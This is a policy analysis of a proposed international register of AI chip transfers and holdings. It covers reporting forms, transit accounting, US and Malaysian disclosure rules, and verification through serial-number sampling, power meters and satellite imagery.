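A yearly import total doesn't show cluster size, which is close to what governments worry about. The training times above apply only to chips in one network. These are reasons to ask on the transfer form which cluster each consignment is for.

The operator decides how to group the chips only after they arrive, and it can regroup them the following year. An exporter reporting the cluster would therefore have to guess, and the importing government could report a different cluster a year later without either being wrong.

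The US needs elaborate rules to follow chips past that point. Under the November 2026 rule, if a data center later starts giving Chinese companies access above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", although no chip has moved. Whoever holds the chips at that time needs the license, even if it had no part in importing them. Sellers must collect evidence of how the data center screens its customers, and if the data center will not provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. A government can demand this of companies that depend on its licenses, but an international register that asked states for such reports would probably get few of them.

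The location of chips is also a poor guide to who uses them, since companies can rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented access abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, or the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. A transfer register would credit those chips to the countries where they are located, and adding a cluster column would not change that.

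The register would also miss chips that never cross a border. Some of the largest clusters are in the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and Huawei's output mostly stays in China. Importing countries would have good reason to call a cluster column unfair, because it would cover their clusters but omit many in the United States and China, the two countries that other governments most want to know about.

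For these reasons, cluster size belongs on a separate page, not on the transfer form. It describes what a country holds.

### A voluntary annex on holdings

States may already add background information on their military holdings to their returns to the UN arms register. A chip register could include a similar annex listing each site, or group of linked sites, above a set amount of computing power on 31 December. The state where the chips are located would fill it in, since it can send an official to look at them.

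Most of the annex's contents have precedents. The 2023 executive order asked for a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies with a special authorization could keep no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a group of allied countries, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. They had to measure that computing power as the aggregate TPP of all the advanced chips that they, their parents and their subsidiaries owned. A government would list each site's chips by model, and the register's staff would calculate the aggregate TPP from the public list.

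A neighboring government learns far more from the annex than from the total in the transfer return. Suppose State B imports 40,000 GB300 GPUs in one year. The return shows 40,000, while the annex might show that 30,000 of them are in one network with an aggregate TPP of 1.8 billion. The annex would omit the other 10,000 because they are scattered among small sites. At 35 percent of their peak 16-bit performance, the 30,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 44 days.

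A threshold of about 150 million TPP would fit the one-year arithmetic and is close to one that officials have already set in megawatts. According to National Law Review, BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts. At one megawatt per 1,000 H100s, that is about 10,000 chips, or 158 million TPP. The two measures will diverge as chips do more computation per watt, so the annex should require both TPP and megawatts.

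The annex would need a linking test for the same reason BIS did. Without one, an operator with 16,000 H100s in two neighboring buildings could report nothing by calling them two sites of 8,000. A form could treat sites as one if the operator has used them together for a single task in the past year or has built a network to do so. If the sites are in different countries, each state would list its own part, even if that part were below the minimum, and name the other state. The staff would then add the parts together. Operators would often already have the figures, since the November rule gives them a reason to track computing power across linked sites.

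Probably few states would volunteer this information. A list of a country's largest AI sites could help a saboteur, and a government might not want to show how small its stock is. But some of the information is hard to hide, because a site that draws tens of megawatts is visible on satellite images and to the local power company. States could give a region instead of an address, or a range such as 150 to 500 million TPP instead of an exact figure, and mark military sites as withheld. Readers could still tell from the range whether a site would need weeks or months for a 10²⁶ run.

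The annex should start as optional, even though the most secretive states will probably leave it blank. If it were compulsory, those states might not take part in the register at all. That would do more damage than a blank annex, because the register would also lose their transfer returns, which are the part that another government can check. The annex should use the same list of models and the same definition of an item as the transfer return, so that a state that fills it in later has no new counting rules to learn.

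## Filling in a return and checking it

Exporters and importers both use the draft form below, which has nine fields. Each line covers transfers of one accelerator model from one country to another in one calendar year.

| Field | What goes in it | Needed? | What the register could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Year in which the chips left the exporting country | Always | The year |
| Partner | For an exporter, the country that will use the chips; for an importer, the country that first exported them | Always | The country |
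| Model | Name on the register's public list | Always | The model, or one total for all models |
| Number of devices | Packaged chips | Always | The number or a band |
| TPP per device | Staff copy it from the list | Calculated | The figure |
| Aggregate TPP | Staff multiply the two fields above | Calculated | The figure or a band |
| Country of manufacture | Country where a plant packaged the chip | Optional | The country |
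| Transit points | Countries where the chips stopped for assembly or testing | If there were any | Nothing |
| Final location | Region or site where the chips will run | Optional | The region or nothing |

A government has to enter only the period, partner, model and number, plus any transit points. The staff calculate both TPP fields, so clerks can't make arithmetic mistakes in them. Country of manufacture helps with tracing but does not affect any total.

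The partner field raises a political problem over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the largest flow of exports would be missing if only UN members could file. Naming Taiwan is also sensitive. China stopped reporting to the UN arms register for nearly a decade from 1998 because the United States had listed arms sales to Taiwan in its returns. The World Trade Organization got around a similar dispute by admitting "separate customs territories" as well as states, and a chip register could let the same territories file returns.

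### An imagined year

Suppose in 2028 State A exports three accelerator models to States B and C. It sends the B300s to State D first, where a company builds them into 200 racks of 72 accelerators each for State B. State A's return would look like this.

| Partner | Model | Devices | TPP per device | Aggregate TPP (millions) | Country of manufacture | Transit points | Final location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
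| State B | Nvidia H200 | 8,000 | 15,832 | 126.7 | State A | None | Capital region |
| State B | Nvidia B300 (in the GB300) | 14,400 | 60,000 | 864.0 | State A | State D | Northern province |
| State C | AMD MI300X | 5,000 | 20,920 | 104.6 | State A | None | Withheld |

The return totals 27,400 devices and 1,095 million TPP, or about 69,200 H100-equivalents by TPP. The B300s are about half of the devices but nearly four fifths of the performance, so a mistake about that lot would distort the whole return.

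Such a mistake is likely if the register has no rule for transit. Customs offices usually record an export by its last known destination, but many record an import by the country that shipped it. The governments could then file the following returns even if they were all careful.

| Return | Direction | Partner | Model | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Export | State B | H200 | 8,000 |
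| State A | Export | State B | B300 | 14,400 |
| State A | Export | State C | MI300X | 5,000 |
| State D | Import | State A | B300 | 14,400 |
| State D | Export | State B | B300 | 14,400 |
| State B | Import | State A | H200 | 8,000 |
| State B | Import | State D | B300 | 14,400 |
| State C | Import | State A | MI300X | 5,000 |

State A reports exporting 14,400 B300s to State B, but State B reports importing none from State A. State D reports importing 14,400 that State A did not list as exports to State D. Adding up the exports would give 41,800 devices, though only 27,400 left a factory, and the total in TPP would be 79 percent too high. Trade statisticians have a similar problem with Rotterdam, where goods on their way to Germany can appear as Dutch imports and exports.

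The register can prevent this by counting each transfer once, from the country that first exports the finished chip to the country that will use it. States A and B then name each other as partners. State D enters the lot on a separate transit line, excluded from the totals, giving the number of chips that arrived and the number that left.

The transit line also accounts for differences in timing. Suppose 50 of the 200 racks are still in State D's workshops when the returns fall due. State A reports 14,400 B300s and State B reports 10,800. State D's transit line lists the other 3,600, so they are not mistaken for missing chips.

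Some server makers buy chips before they have a customer, so State A may not know who will use them. In that case, State A should name State D as the partner, and State D should report a re-export when the maker sells the servers abroad. The staff would subtract re-exports from State D's imports and leave re-exports out of the world total. Chips still on State D's transit line after 12 months should become its imports, because otherwise a country could keep a permanent stock on that line.

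Transit can include testing as well as assembly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires H200s bound for China to undergo independent testing in the United States. A chip that TSMC made in Taiwan would therefore enter and leave the United States before reaching its buyer, and the United States would be a transit point, not the importer.

The column should list only places where the chips physically stop. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore would not belong on any line of the form for those chips.

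### What the United States already collects

The US rule of November 2026 requires something close to a monthly chip return as the condition for license-free sales to US-headquartered buyers in four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. The body of Katten's article, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Morrison Foerster all put the reporting duty on the exporter, though one line in Katten's summary suggests that the buyers must report.

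The exporter must file by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, each report gives the product name, TPP, quantity, date, the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the paragraph of the export-control list that covers the chip, and the stock number.

The reports use two units, devices and total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's list does not specify whether a rack counts as one item or 72, or whether the TPP covers one chip or the whole sale. A register's staff would need to know both before adding up twelve months of reports.

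Other buyers in the five countries need a license, and the application already requires similar figures. Applicants have to state the total TPP of each item and attach a purchase order, according to CustomsMobile, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on the order. BIS will have figures for both exempt and licensed sales, although some licensed chips may never ship. It could fill in much of a return for those countries without asking companies for anything new except transit points and the country of manufacture.

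A legal route from company reports to an international return also exists. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 743*, which contains the new monthly report, has another section under which exporters report certain conventional arms. The US government draws on those reports for its returns to the UN arms register. A chip return could work the same way if the United States agreed to share totals that it now collects for its own enforcement.

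### Malaysia's planned disclosure

Malaysia plans a law that would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Operators would also disclose their locations and largest cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had not said whether operators would have to give GPU models or serial numbers.

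| | US monthly reports | Malaysia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The exporter | The data center operator |
| Units | Devices and TPP | Devices and electricity use |
| Chips covered | Advanced chips under US controls, sold to US-headquartered buyers in five countries | GPUs under US controls |
| What identifies the chip | Product name and stock number | Not announced |
| Location | Final destination and end users | Location of the data center |

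The number of GPUs would reveal little about computing power without their models. Electricity figures narrow the possibilities somewhat, but operators need to know whether to report a site's capacity in megawatts or its consumption in megawatt-hours, since only consumption falls when servers are idle.

Johari says that GPUs outside US controls will not need to be declared, so Malaysia's figures would miss chips designed to fall just below the US cut-offs. The figures would also change whenever the United States changed its list, so a register that relied on them could show Malaysian imports falling only because the United States had relaxed a control.

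### Comparing returns with sales records

The easiest check is to compare what the exporter and the importer reported. The staff can do this on the day the returns arrive and ask both governments about any large difference. It catches clerical errors and chips that left for one country but ended up in another. It also gives governments some reason not to leave out a purchase, because the exporter may report it.

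The check works only if the two governments get their figures from different sources. On 1 December 2026 Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. If Malaysia filled in its return from that list, the two returns would match whether or not the figures were correct. Malaysia's figures would have to come from its customs service or the data centers, and it could use the American list to find importers who had not reported. Singapore may already be able to supply its own figures, since Wong says his government tracks how companies deploy the chips that stay in the country.

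Matching also fails when both governments believe the same false papers. If a smuggler sends chips from State A to a real buyer in State B and then on to a third country, both returns will show an ordinary sale. Detecting this requires evidence of where the chips went after delivery.

Chipmakers' sales records can be used to check an exporter's return. For each model, foreign and domestic sales should add up to the number sold, allowing for stock in warehouses. Chipmakers already have to keep some of these records by country, because a condition in the Federal Register text of the January 2026 rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what US customers receive, and checking compliance requires both totals.

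Sales records already account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is only about 5 percent of the world's stock, but enough for several leading clusters.

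### Sampling serial numbers and visiting sites

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. If they pick chips at random from the serial numbers on a government's list and ask the operator to show each one, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

Suppose State B has declared 14,400 B300s and secretly sold 2 percent of them, or 288. Checking a sample of 150 gives about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one missing. If 10 percent are missing, a sample of 29 gives the same chance. The sample size needed depends very little on the size of the site, so sampling is most efficient at the large sites that matter most.

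The sample has to be random across the whole site. The 288 missing chips might be four whole racks out of 200. Inspectors who checked every chip in three racks would look at 216 chips, more than in the random sample, but would have only about a 6 percent chance of picking a missing rack. They also need to visit an operator's sites at about the same time, or the operator could move chips from one site to the next ahead of them.

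*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers physical inspection the approach governments could use immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to show that none left. Alternatively, servers in known places could check each chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. This method requires new chips or an added processor, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. However, inspectors would not have to enter the building, and the chip may reveal only its general location.

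Inspections depend on the host government's consent. Singapore allowed a US check at the data center company Megaspeed in June 2025, after Singapore's police and customs began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted several entities affiliated with Megaspeed, which says it takes its duties under US export law seriously. An inspection can confirm that chips were in the racks that day, but not who has been using them or where they went afterward.

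### What an electricity meter can show

Electricity use is attractive as a check because a power company already measures it and the operator does not have to open the server room. Suppose a site in State B declares 8,000 H200s, and the power company's records show an average draw of 9.3 megawatts. The number of chips that this could supply is:

number of chips = site power ÷ (power per chip at full load × average load × PUE)

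PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. The power that doesn't reach them goes mostly to cooling. An eight-GPU H200 server draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. The GPU itself uses 700 watts of that, and processors, memory, fans and network equipment use the rest. The load and PUE below are plausible assumptions, not measurements.

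| | Fewest chips | Middle estimate | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average load | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| PUE | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Site power per H200 | 1,721 W | 1,160 W | 733 W |
| H200s that 9.3 MW could supply | about 5,400 | about 8,000 | about 12,700 |

The middle estimate agrees with the declared 8,000 chips, but the reading would also be plausible if the operator had sold 2,600 of them abroad or were hiding another 4,700. Measuring the power that reaches the computers would remove the uncertainty about PUE, but the range would still be about 6,200 to 11,200 chips because most of the uncertainty comes from the load.

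The estimate also depends on the inspectors knowing the chip model. If the site held eight-GPU B200 servers, which draw up to about 14.3 kilowatts each, the middle assumptions would give about 5,700 chips. Their combined TPP would be about 206 million, over 60% more than the 127 million estimated for H200s.

Tom's Hardware makes the same criticism of Malaysia's plan. It says that accurately counting accelerators from power alone is virtually impossible, because Nvidia's GPUs have different power ratings and do not necessarily draw their rated power. The other equipment and the PUE vary from site to site, and chips may wait a long time between import and installation. It concludes that reliable checks would need physical inventories or some way to track individual processors.

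A meter can still expose large gaps, though the criticism is right about counting. If the same site drew only 1 megawatt, it could be running about 1,400 H200s on the most generous assumptions, and inspectors would have good reason to ask where the other 6,600 were. The operator might have them in boxes, which an inspector could confirm. A supervised test with every server at full load would narrow the range further, but inspectors would have to see what was drawing the power, since electric heaters can produce the same reading.

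Malaysia also intends to charge operators for all the electricity capacity they reserve, used or not. Operators would then have less reason to reserve far more than they need, so a large gap between a site's reserved capacity and its use would become more suspicious.

### What the 2026 taxonomy finds feasible

All these checks start from declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy, published in July 2026, also covers undeclared chips. It divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding hidden chips.

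Tracking new chips should remain feasible however small the clusters that matter become, because so few companies can make the chips. The supply chain depends on TSMC, three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. This helps a register of transfers, which depends mainly on those companies' records. Hidden sites, though, get much harder to find as they shrink.

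| Site size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the four smaller ones. Electricity records also work better for large sites. An earlier estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to examine one by one, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power all day, so a large load alone does not identify an AI site.

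Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles and sovereignty, any of which could block a check that works technically.

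A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. Its total TPP is close to the 150 million that would suit an annex on holdings, so outsiders could check many of that annex's entries from satellite images. This match will not last, because newer chips need less power for the same TPP. About 2,600 GB300 GPUs have the same TPP as 10,000 H100s but need roughly half the power, so a site with that many is already too small for satellites to find reliably. An importer could therefore hide a cluster of military interest in an ordinary building, and the exporter's return might be the only public sign that the chips exist.

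### Keeping orders confidential

Companies will object that a return reveals their orders. If State C has one cloud company and imports 5,000 MI300Xs, everyone will know what that company bought, from whom and roughly when. A competitor could estimate the company's capacity, and a rival chipmaker would learn which customer to approach. Governments have similar worries about their armed forces and national AI projects. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times said that most Malaysian data centre operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that some only rent out space and power and may not know who uses the chips. He wants a secure and confidential reporting system before anything else.

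*The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, in The Business Times, reports that the new US rules require Singapore buyers to give suppliers detailed information about where the products go and who will use them. Washington can therefore learn about most large purchases of American chips without a register, and an importer's return would mainly inform its neighbors and China. A government that is more concerned about its neighbors having this information than about Washington having it may still refuse to file one.

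Delaying publication is the simplest way to protect commercial information. Returns for 2028 would be due by the end of May 2029, so an order from January 2028 would be about 17 months old when it was published. Holding the figures for another year would make them nearly useless to a competitor. It would also make them nearly useless to a government that wanted warning of a build-up, since the buyer could have trained several AI models by then. Delay therefore makes more sense for company names and accelerator models than for national totals.

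Bands hide exact quantities, but adding them together produces a wide range. If the register published State B's 8,000 H200s and 14,400 B300s each as "5,000 to 20,000", a reader could conclude only that State B had imported between 379 million and 1,517 million TPP, a fourfold range. If the staff instead added the exact figures first, they could publish the total of 991 million TPP as "500 million to 1 billion TPP", a twofold range that would not reveal the models. Staff must also match returns before rounding, because two different numbers can fall in the same band.

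A closed file would let the staff do that. Governments would send exact quantities, transit points and sites to the secretariat, which would publish only totals and a list of lines that did not match. The IAEA handles states' nuclear accounts in much this way. On a smaller scale, BIS asks companies that comment on its November rule to submit one version marked "business confidential" and another marked "public". It recommends scanning a paper copy of the public version, because text blacked out in a digital file sometimes remains readable.

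A file listing the world's large AI sites would attract spies, and some governments would distrust any secretariat staffed by their rivals' citizens. The secretariat can reduce the damage from a leak by leaving the most sensitive details, such as lists of serial numbers, with national governments. To compare their lists, the exporting and importing governments could agree on a secret key and use it to turn each serial number into a scrambled code. The same number always gives the same code, so the secretariat's staff could find codes that appear on only one list without learning any serial numbers. The two governments would then look up those chips themselves. Site addresses are harder to protect because an inspector eventually needs them, but a government could withhold each address until it agrees to a visit.
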